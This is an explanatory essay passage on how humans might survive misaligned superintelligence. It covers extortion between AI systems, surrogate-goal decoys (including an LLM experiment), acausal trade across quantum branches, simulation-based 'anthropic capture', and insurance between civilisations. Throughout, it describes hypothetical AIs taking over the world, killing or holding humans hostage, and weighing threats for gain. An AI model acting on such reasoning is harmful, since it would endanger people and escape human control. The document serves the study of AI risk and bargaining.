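The threat is worth making whenever *g*, the chance that the friendly system gives in, is above about 0.2 per cent. A friendly system that believed the threat would give up 5,000 billionths rather than lose the people, whom it values at 10,000 billionths.

A system that cares nothing for people could use them as hostages only if another system cared enough about them to give up resources for their safety. If that friendly system would give up more to prevent torture than to prevent death, the threatener has a reason to threaten torture. Greenblatt expects that using people in threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. Tobias Baumann similarly warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that if an AI learns what humans want and tries to provide it, another AI could extort resources from it by threatening to violate those wishes as effectively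 as possible, such as by killing people.

An extortionist harms people only to influence someone else. A system that wants to build on the Earth might ask for payment to spare it, but this is not extortion if the system would build there even when nobody could pay it to stop. A commenter under *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* compared this case to a bank that repossesses a house when the owner stops paying the mortgage. The bank isn't bluffing, because repossession is in its interest anyway. If a friendly system treated every demand as extortion and refused to pay, it could lose people it might have saved at a fair price. Baumann says it is quite difficult to tell threats from mutually beneficial trade.

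### Refusing and banning threats

A system that everyone knows will never pay is a poor target for extortion. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* proposes a softer policy, which is to pay just rarely enough that threats lose money on average. Its example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A fair arrangement is worth 2 to each driver. A driver who commits to going straight gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 if they crash. The other driver can then swerve 97 per cent of the time, which leaves the aggressor with an average of 1.85:

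0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85

That is less than 2, so the aggressor would have done better to cooperate, and there is only a 3 per cent chance of a crash.

This policy works much less well for hostages, because killing them takes so few resources. In the earlier example, the friendly system could give in at most 0.2 per cent of the time without making threats profitable. If another system made the threat anyway and meant it, the hostages would die more than 99.8 per cent of the time. If carrying out the threat used up 5,000 billionths instead of 10, the friendly system could give in almost half the time.

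A rational system might still threaten a target that ignores threats if it committed to the threat before learning of that policy, perhaps because it expected a different one. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, raised this problem in the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. A target gains by committing to ignore threats, but a threatener likewise gains by committing to ignore such commitments. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource, and each learns too late that the other has done the same.

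Being able to read one another's code may not solve this. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that it makes both aggressive and cooperative commitments more credible. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. Baumann adds that a firm commitment never to give in to threats could provoke threateners to punish the people it was meant to protect, in order to discourage others from making such commitments.

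Systems could also agree to ban threats. Systems indifferent to humans would have a selfish reason to join, because a rival could threaten their factories or crystals just as it could threaten people. The ban might then protect humans from being used for extortion, even if only one system valued them. But it would have to cover things a system values but doesn't own, and the other systems would have to be able to enforce it against the strongest one. It also would not stop a system that harms people for its own satisfaction and demands nothing.

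### Decoys

A surrogate goal is a harmless decoy for threats to target. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann first published it in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. In Baumann's example, Alice fears that someone will threaten to kill her for money, so she changes her goals to also care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a sphere rather than killing her.

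A friendly system could similarly come to dislike a threatener burning 10 billionths of its own resources as much as it dislikes the death of humanity. Threatening to burn those resources would then give the threatener the same chance of a ransom, at the same risk, as threatening humanity, and people would survive even if it carried out the threat. But if the friendly system gave in to the new threat less often than it would have given in to the old one, the threatener would go back to threatening people.

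The threatener also has to believe that the change is real. The two threats must stay equally attractive as circumstances change, although Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that both sides may be unsure exactly how attractive each one is. The decoy should be able to grow, so that a threatener who wants more leverage makes a bigger sphere instead of adding people to the threat.

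Having several friendly systems makes this harder. Suppose five of them would each give up 2,000 billionths to protect people, and each adopts a different decoy. A threatener could extract at most 2,000 billionths by threatening one decoy but 10,000 by threatening people, so it has a reason to ignore the decoys. Baumann suggests that agents with shared goals need matching decoys, but he doesn't know how they would coordinate on them.

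Decoys also don't protect the friendly system's resources. If it holds 1 per cent of all resources and gives up 5,000 billionths of the total after each successful threat, 2,000 such threats would leave it with nothing to offer other systems in return for sparing the Earth.

Oesterheld and Conitzer formalize the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They imagine two countries that want the same oil-rich desert and let expert representatives decide whether to claim it. If both representatives send an army, a devastating war follows. The countries can instead tell them to send only their leaders, but to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as a war. Since the new game has the same structure as the old one, the representatives should claim the desert as often as before. But when both claim it, the result is a harmless standoff. Oesterheld and Conitzer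 call this a safe Pareto improvement because neither country ends up worse off, however the representatives play. Each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, or one could send an army against an unarmed rival.

With this approach, the players don't have to agree on who would have won. Two players in Chicken could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but a player who expects the other to swerve anyway has no reason to accept. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let players play a symbolic copy of the game and commit to acting on the result. In one example, a clash gives each player −2 in the copy instead of −9, and no other outcome is worse for either player than in the original. But if there are several such copies, the players have to bargain over which to use. In randomly generated games, allowing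 payments between players made improvements much more common but tended to make this bargaining harder.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested decoys on language models in 101 scenarios. Typically, a rival threatened to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless the business left a market. The decoy threat was to burn the $100. Instructing models to treat the two threats alike worked poorly. Training a model on suitable examples worked much better, as did using separate prompts to detect a decoy threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat and respond to the rewritten version. The separate prompts also had the fewest side effects.

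The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and they could only give in or refuse. A real target has other options, such as running its own advertisements in reply to hostile ones. A friendly system might similarly move people to shelters, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a threat to burn money.

Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule against an AI ever changing its values without human approval. An AI under this rule could not adopt a surrogate goal after a war had killed everyone who could approve it, and a friendly system might have the same problem if its overseers were hostages.

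### A friendly system against a hostile one

Decoys protect people from extortionists who don't care what happens to them, but not from a system that wants people to suffer, because burning money instead would not satisfy it.

A friendly system might be able to give a hostile one resources in exchange for sparing people. If the hostile system would give up 20 billionths of all resources to see people die and the friendly one would give up 10,000 billionths to save them, any transfer between those amounts would leave both better off. But such deals would give other systems a reason to become hostile, or to build hostile successors, to obtain resources. The friendly system would therefore have to find out how the hostility arose before agreeing to a deal.

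A merger could be worse for people. Suppose a friendly and a hostile system each have a weight of 0.01 in a merged utility function. Human survival adds *h* to the friendly system's score and subtracts *e* from the hostile one's. If sparing people takes a billionth of all resources from the rest, the total changes by about:

0.01*h* − 0.01*e* − 0.000000001

If *h* and *e* are equal, they cancel out, and the merged system kills everyone for the sake of a billionth.

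If the two systems fight instead, they might still agree to limit the damage. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80 per cent and threatens to set off a doomsday device. They can keep these demands but agree to fight without the device if talks fail. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, calls this renegotiation. Under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each would choose to take part, and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything. But a hostile system would have to gain enough in some other way to accept a fallback that spared people.

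The systems could also divide people between them. Peace among the systems would then be no comfort to the people on the hostile side.

### When being ignored would be better

The comparison depends on how bad the worst outcome is. In the next table, a good life scores 1 and death scores 0. The table gives the average score per person under two views of how bad a life of torment is.

| Outcome | Average if torment scores −1 | Average if torment scores −100 |
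|---|---|---|
| Every system is indifferent and everyone dies | 0 | 0 |
| A friendly system protects everyone | 1 | 1 |
| A friendly and a hostile system divide people equally | 0 | −49.5 |
| A friendly system protects everyone, but with a 1% chance that a threatener torments them instead | 0.98 | −0.01 |

If indifferent systems would kill everyone anyway, a threat of death cannot leave humans worse off for having a system that values them. Being ignored is better only if having such a system brings a large enough risk of something worse than death. On the harsher view of torment in the table, a 1 per cent chance is just enough. There could also be more than eight billion victims. If uploading humanity takes a trillionth of all resources, which is Greenblatt's figure, a threatener willing to use 10 billionths could run ten thousand copies of everyone.

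Being ignored is also more attractive if indifferent systems would leave people alone, perhaps because they had settled elsewhere and had no use for the Earth. People would then gain little from a friendly system's protection, and its willingness to give up resources to keep them safe could give a distant system its only reason to come back and threaten them.

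## Whether aliens, other worlds or simulators could be the interested party

Aliens, humans in another version of history, or anyone running the world as a simulation might offer something in exchange for human survival. People could then live even if every system on Earth were otherwise indifferent to them. Greenblatt estimates a 68 per cent chance that a small motive would save people, which falls to 28 per cent without such offers from outside the Earth.

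Looking so far away is appealing because there are so many candidates. Even if only one civilisation in a billion would ever give up resources to save humans, the chance that at least one in ten billion would do so is over 99.99 per cent.

However, a larger universe also contains more species in need of rescue. If half of all civilisations lose control of their AI and one in a billion becomes a rescuer, each rescuer has 500 million species to save, whether there are ten billion civilisations or ten trillion. Having more civilisations makes it more certain that a rescuer exists, but doesn't increase the resources it can devote to each species.

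### Selling records of people to aliens

An AI that killed everyone might still keep scans of their brains in case someone later wanted to buy them. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after AI. The AI's probes spread through space until they meet aliens with a superintelligence of their own. Some of the aliens buy a copy of the scans and run digital humans in a kind of zoo, for their own purposes. These humans can debate whether everyone really died, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider the outcome a happy ending.

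An AI could store a record of humanity because someone might later buy it. Suppose storing the record uses 1 unit of energy, and there is a one in a thousand chance of meeting a buyer who would pay 10,000 units. The record would be worth 10 units on average, so even an AI indifferent to humanity would store it.

If the AI can store people as a file, it has much less reason to keep them alive. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common they would already have conquered the Earth. Two civilisations that far apart, both expanding at nearly the speed of light, would meet after about 50 million years. Storing a file for that long would take almost no resources, but a living population would need food and sunlight the whole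 time.

The AI also has no reason to sell uploaded people only to kind buyers. In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt pointed out that copying an upload takes almost no resources, so a kind buyer might not have to outbid anyone. But the AI could then sell another copy to a cruel buyer. Soares mostly recommends expecting oblivion after an intelligence explosion. If copies of people wake up somewhere, he expects their situation to be weird rather than nice, because many entities would be bidding and few of them would be friendly.

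Some of the buyers could be human. Soares imagines that humans who succeeded elsewhere might offer a star to any AI that had saved a copy of its makers. AIs that could predict such offers would have a reason to save copies.

### Payment from another branch of history

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into branches, all of them real. Humans might build a friendly superintelligence in some branches and lose control of one in others. Nothing can pass between the branches, but some people think the superintelligences in them could still cooperate through acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate act on predictions of each other's choices.

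Suppose the successful and unsuccessful branches have equal weight, and the AI in the unsuccessful ones wants paperclips. The successful humans own galaxies and would be willing to give up ten planets to save an Earth. They work out what the AI would do, and fill ten planets with paperclips only if it would spare people. The AI works this out too. Sparing people means giving up one planet but gaining ten in the successful branches, so it produces more paperclips overall.

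More generally, let *s* be the weight of the branches where humans succeed and *f* the weight of those where they fail. If sparing people takes resources *c* and the successful humans pay *a*, an AI whose satisfaction rises steadily with resources gains from the deal when:

*sa* > *fc*

The AI must care about paperclips it will never see and have the right decision theory, which is its rule for choosing between actions. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. An AI that followed it would refuse the trade, because nothing it does can affect another branch. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, so an AI that followed it could spare people because doing so is evidence that humans in other branches are making paperclips in return. Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that would have looked best before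 the AI learned which branch it was in.

The humans also need a reason to give something in return, since their survival is already settled. A similar case in philosophy is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who is very good at reading people finds a man stranded in the desert, and will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her there. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing, so a man who considers only the effects of his actions wouldn't pay. The driver can tell, so she leaves him behind. Soares would pay even without having promised to, because when he imagines refusing at the cash machine, he imagines having been left to die in the desert.

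Other commenters doubted that successful humans would feel bound by what their ancestors wanted. One compared them to an adult who ignores a childhood vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought the adult probably would honour the vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Another objection was that the humans could instead create more happy people in their own branch. That would produce as many good lives, but it wouldn't satisfy Matolcsi, who wants the people in the other branch not to be killed.

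Developers might also prepare an AI for such deals in advance. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) looked for ways to give an AI acceptable values that would be less than ideal but easier to implement. According to *Value porosity*, an announcement from the Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed, this could involve a creative use of acausal trade if developers were not confident they could ensure a good outcome.

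### Sparing people in case it is a test

An AI might spare people because it suspects that its world is a simulation and that someone outside is watching how it behaves. Matolcsi traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who suggested it on a mailing list in 2007. Nelson's blog posts from that year, including *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), explain it with a puzzle about two programmers.

Alice can build a friendly AI. Bob thinks he can too, but his AI would seize the world to protect its own reward. Nobody else knows which of them is competent, so they toss a coin to decide who builds. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will copy Bob's AI and show the copy exactly what it would have seen if Bob had won. Her AI will shut the copy down unless it leaves people reasonably free.

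If Bob wins, his AI can't tell whether it is the original or Alice's copy. Nelson sets its reward at 1 if it takes over without regard for people and gets away with it, and at 0.999 if it spares them. If it assigns probability *q* to being the copy, disregarding people yields an average reward of 1 − *q*, so it spares them whenever *q* is above 0.001. Alice's announcement raises the chance of a tolerable outcome from 50 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

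Nelson found a precedent in a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a human villain learns that he may be a duplicate who will suffer if he doesn't surrender. Elga concluded that the villain should let this deter him, but wasn't entirely comfortable with this conclusion. Nelson thought that no human would accept such an argument, and that an AI might destroy the world before considering it or hold as an axiom that its world was real. He thought the chance of success was small but not negligible.

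Bostrom later discussed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". The EA Forum's *Anthropic capture* defines this as a method of control in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to do what its simulators would reward.

Matolcsi turned the idea into a detailed proposal in September 2024:

1. Humans in some successful future build an aligned superintelligence and settle much of the universe.
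2. They simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that is only just clever enough to take over. If necessary, the humans use real planets and watch them with tiny robots.
3. When an AI takes over in a simulation, they watch to see whether it prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival but otherwise leaves people unharmed.
4. The AI must also change its own code so that it will never harm people and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it tests whether its world is real or makes itself much more intelligent.
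5. If it does all this, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, they stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on.

An AI in the real world would face the same choice without knowing that its world was real. After changing its code to protect humans, it could go on to conquer the rest of the universe. It would gradually become more confident that it wasn't in a simulation, but the protection would already be in place.

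Let *q* now be the probability that the AI is in one of these simulations. If it complies, it gains ten planets with probability *q* and loses one with probability 1 − *q*, so it should comply if *q* is more than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the reward were a thousand planets, a *q* of 0.1 per cent would be enough. Ten planets is an illustration, and Matolcsi would offer far more if sparing people also delayed the AI's expansion.

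He also listed what he would pay for other behaviour:

| What the AI does in the simulation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Leaves people alone | 10 planets, minus a share for the people it killed while taking over |
| Also improves the Earth in ways its inhabitants don't really mind | 20 planets |
| Leaves only some free humans permanently alive | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone but runs their uploads | 2 planets, if the uploads are conscious as people are |

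Soares argued that people don't know how to specify what they want well enough to bargain for it. Matolcsi replied that the AI only has to predict what the simulators would reward, not design an ideal society, and that it made similar predictions during training about what people would approve of. This is a good answer as long as the simulators want roughly what Matolcsi wants.

### What the simulations add

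Nelson's version punishes disobedience by shutting the AI down, which makes it a threat, and a sophisticated AI may ignore threats. Matolcsi tries to avoid this by ensuring the AI is always better off for having been simulated, even if it refuses. Soares still thought the offer would amount to a threat against an AI that cared only about its own experiences.

Soares also argued that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that cares about the outside world. To an AI that maximizes paperclips, a million simulations that each give it ten planets are worth the same as one that gives it ten million. Matolcsi accepted this but would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over may not reason this carefully and may be swayed by the probability that it is in one.

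Simulations could therefore influence AIs that would never take part in acausal trade:

| The AI's decision theory | Selling records to aliens | Payment from another branch | Reward from simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Works | Fails, since the AI can't affect other branches | Works if the AI thinks it may be simulated |
| Evidential | Works | Works if the AI's choice is good evidence about the payers' choice | Works, and accurate prediction may be enough |
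| Updateless | Works | Works if the payers can predict the AI | Works, but only the total payment matters |

Greenblatt raised a timing problem that particularly affects the trade between branches. An AI gives up the most by sparing people during and just after its takeover, when it may not yet be clever enough to predict what distant humans would do. If the humans know that the AI can't predict them, they know that keeping their side of the trade won't influence it, so the trade doesn't happen. He thought a clear commitment in advance might help. Matolcsi wrote his post partly to give future AIs evidence that people would keep their side.

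One commenter objected that AIs could run simulations too. After wiping out humanity, an AI could simulate young AIs and reward those that had simply pursued their goals. Matolcsi answered that the rewards would take more resources than the simulations. Some humans would give up many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI that valued all planets equally would lose by giving up several to gain one. He therefore expected AIs to find it hard to offer more than humans would.

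There may also be too many possible simulators. Another commenter asked whether people should be kinder to crows, in case the descendants of crows rule another branch and reward species that treated their relatives well. Matolcsi thought this was much less likely, since no crow ever feared that primates would take over and wished for a way to restrain them. But if an AI can think of a thousand simulators with different goals, the probability that it is in a simulation run by ones who favor humanity may be too low to make sparing people worthwhile.

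Like other small motives, the simulators' rewards would not restrain an AI in the middle of a fight. Matolcsi accepted that it would still use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chance of winning the universe. If there were a hundred systems, the rewards would protect the Earth only if every system able to ruin it took the simulators seriously.

### Whether enough humans succeed elsewhere

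Soares's main objection to trade between branches was that humans who had something to trade may be far too rare. Whether humans succeed in controlling AI may depend on how hard the engineering problem is, which is the same in every branch. In that case nearly all branches end the same way, and an estimate that humanity has a 20 per cent chance of success reflects uncertainty about which way they end, rather than the share of branches in which humans succeed.

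As an extreme case, he imagined that humanity would need 75 quantum coin tosses to go its way. Success would then have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²². These are the payments the formula requires, if every branch has the same resources:

| Weight of the branches where humans succeed | Payment needed if sparing people takes one planet | Payment needed if it takes a billionth of all resources |
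|---|---|---|
| One half | More than 1 planet | More than a billionth of all resources |
| 1 per cent | More than 99 planets | About a ten-millionth |
| One in ten billion | About ten billion planets | Ten times everything they own |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | About 4 × 10²² planets | Far more than everything they own |

Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that Soares's own career is evidence against such a tiny weight. A small quantum event could have prevented his birth. If his work reduces the risk of disaster by even one in ten billion, a single event decades ago can change the risk by that much, so successful branches must have at least roughly that weight, which is about four trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵. Matolcsi argued that if Soares's work made less difference than that, Soares would do more good by paying for mosquito nets.

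Soares agreed that 75 well-chosen events would very likely be enough if they could start fifty years ago, but he didn't think they could save people who already heard the AI's factories coming. The reply also establishes only a minimum. At one in ten billion, the successful humans could buy back a planet but not compensate an AI for a billionth of its resources.

How long ago the branches split also affects how many civilisations succeed and how much reason they have to save us. Humans whose history split from ours last year would remember the same friends and want to save them, but if we fail, almost all of those humans probably fail too. More civilisations succeed among those that split off thousands of years ago or evolved on another planet, but they have far more doomed populations to choose from and less reason to choose ours. Soares thought that relying on distant civilisations instead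 of close ones replaces the first problem with the second.

Another of his objections, that not every AI wants paperclips, matters less than it seems. Some might want giant gold obelisks, and the successful humans wouldn't know which AI had killed their relatives. Suppose, however, that there are a thousand equally common goals, and each group of successful humans picks one at random and devotes ten planets to it. The paperclip AI receives planets in only a thousandth of the successful branches, but it also controls only a thousandth of the unsuccessful ones. If success and failure are equally common, it still gains ten planets for each one it gives up.

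Soares thought the humans would waste most of their resources on AIs that never existed in any branch. Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that a panel of judges would side with him, and Soares conceded the point while they were working out the terms. He accepted that the humans could get a realistic sample by watching real aliens in their own region and testing the AIs those aliens built. But he thought this made the scheme equivalent to selling people to nearby aliens, and that it would be simpler for the humans to approach the AI openly and buy its makers.

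### Insurance between civilisations

Civilisations that don't yet know whether they will keep control of their AI might agree to rescue one another. Greenblatt imagines three planets, each with a 50 per cent chance of losing control. Their inhabitants would give up as much as a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. They agree that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs on the others to spare their makers.

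If the outcomes are independent, all three planets fail only one time in eight, so the agreement raises each planet's chance of survival from 50 to 87.5 per cent. If all three outcomes depend on one shared fact about how hard the problem is, the planets succeed or fail together and the agreement does not help. If the two cases are equally likely, the chance of survival rises to about 69 per cent.

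Soares objected that competent civilisations wouldn't join, because with a little more thought they could tell that they were likely to succeed and that others were not. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour who asks healthy people to share a cancer insurance policy. They might give the smoker money out of kindness, but not as insurance.

Greenblatt answered that people would want to join at the age of ten, before anyone had started smoking. Suppose each civilisation could find out, by thinking harder, whether its risk was almost zero or almost 100 per cent. Before finding out, they would all prefer to have the agreement. An updateless civilisation would therefore keep to it even after learning that its own risk was almost zero. Soares replied that we should be suspicious of an offer that is valid only if you don't think about it too hard. A civilisation's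 competence also depends on how well it reasons, so it may be unable to set aside knowledge of its risk as it could the result of a coin toss.

This version of the argument relies on a strong assumption, that a civilisation would honour an agreement that nobody actually made and that no longer benefits it. Civilisations that care about strangers in other branches wouldn't need such a theory, because they could offer resources simply to save them. Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than insurance to secure human survival. His wild guess was that insurance had a 35 per cent chance of mattering if kindness wasn't already enough, or 20 per cent on Soares's more pessimistic view of AI.

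The amounts could also be small. Soares summed up the argument by supposing that each civilisation gives up a millionth of its resources, one in a thousand succeeds, and the AI demands a thousand times as much to cover distance, transaction costs and better offers. A doomed civilisation would then receive a trillionth of its universe. By Greenblatt's estimates, that might be enough for uploads but probably not for living people. The insurers might also give the AI nothing, since Soares thought they could recreate the dead in their own simulations instead.

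### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Caspar Oesterheld has proposed a kind of cooperation among agents who reason in much the same way but want different things. If the universe is large enough, it contains many such agents. When one of them decides to help the others, that is evidence that the others are deciding to help too, so the cooperation doesn't depend on identifying a particular partner or predicting what that partner will do.

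Suppose two such agents can each keep 1 unit or give the other 3, and that they make the same choice with probability *r*. An agent that gives can expect 3*r*, while one that keeps can expect 1 + 3(1 − *r*). An evidential reasoner therefore gives when *r* is above two thirds. A causal reasoner always keeps, because its choice doesn't affect the other agent. With very many agents, a much weaker link between their choices can be enough, since each choice is slight evidence about all the others.

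An AI that reasoned like this would partly pursue the goals of the other cooperators, particularly where it could do so easily. The AI that controls the Earth is unusually able to spare humans, so it might do that while agents elsewhere made some of the things it wants. It would need to use evidential reasoning or something close to it, care about what happens in places it can't reach, and believe that enough other agents think as it does, but it would not need to suspect that it was in a simulation.

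One commenter under Matolcsi's post guessed that humans had a 15 per cent chance of surviving through something like this, but was pretty uncertain how it would work out. Even if it works, the AI would serve whatever its distant partners want, and they may not want living humans. As in a merger, the agents who care about species like ours could have too little influence to prevail over those who would prefer gold obelisks.
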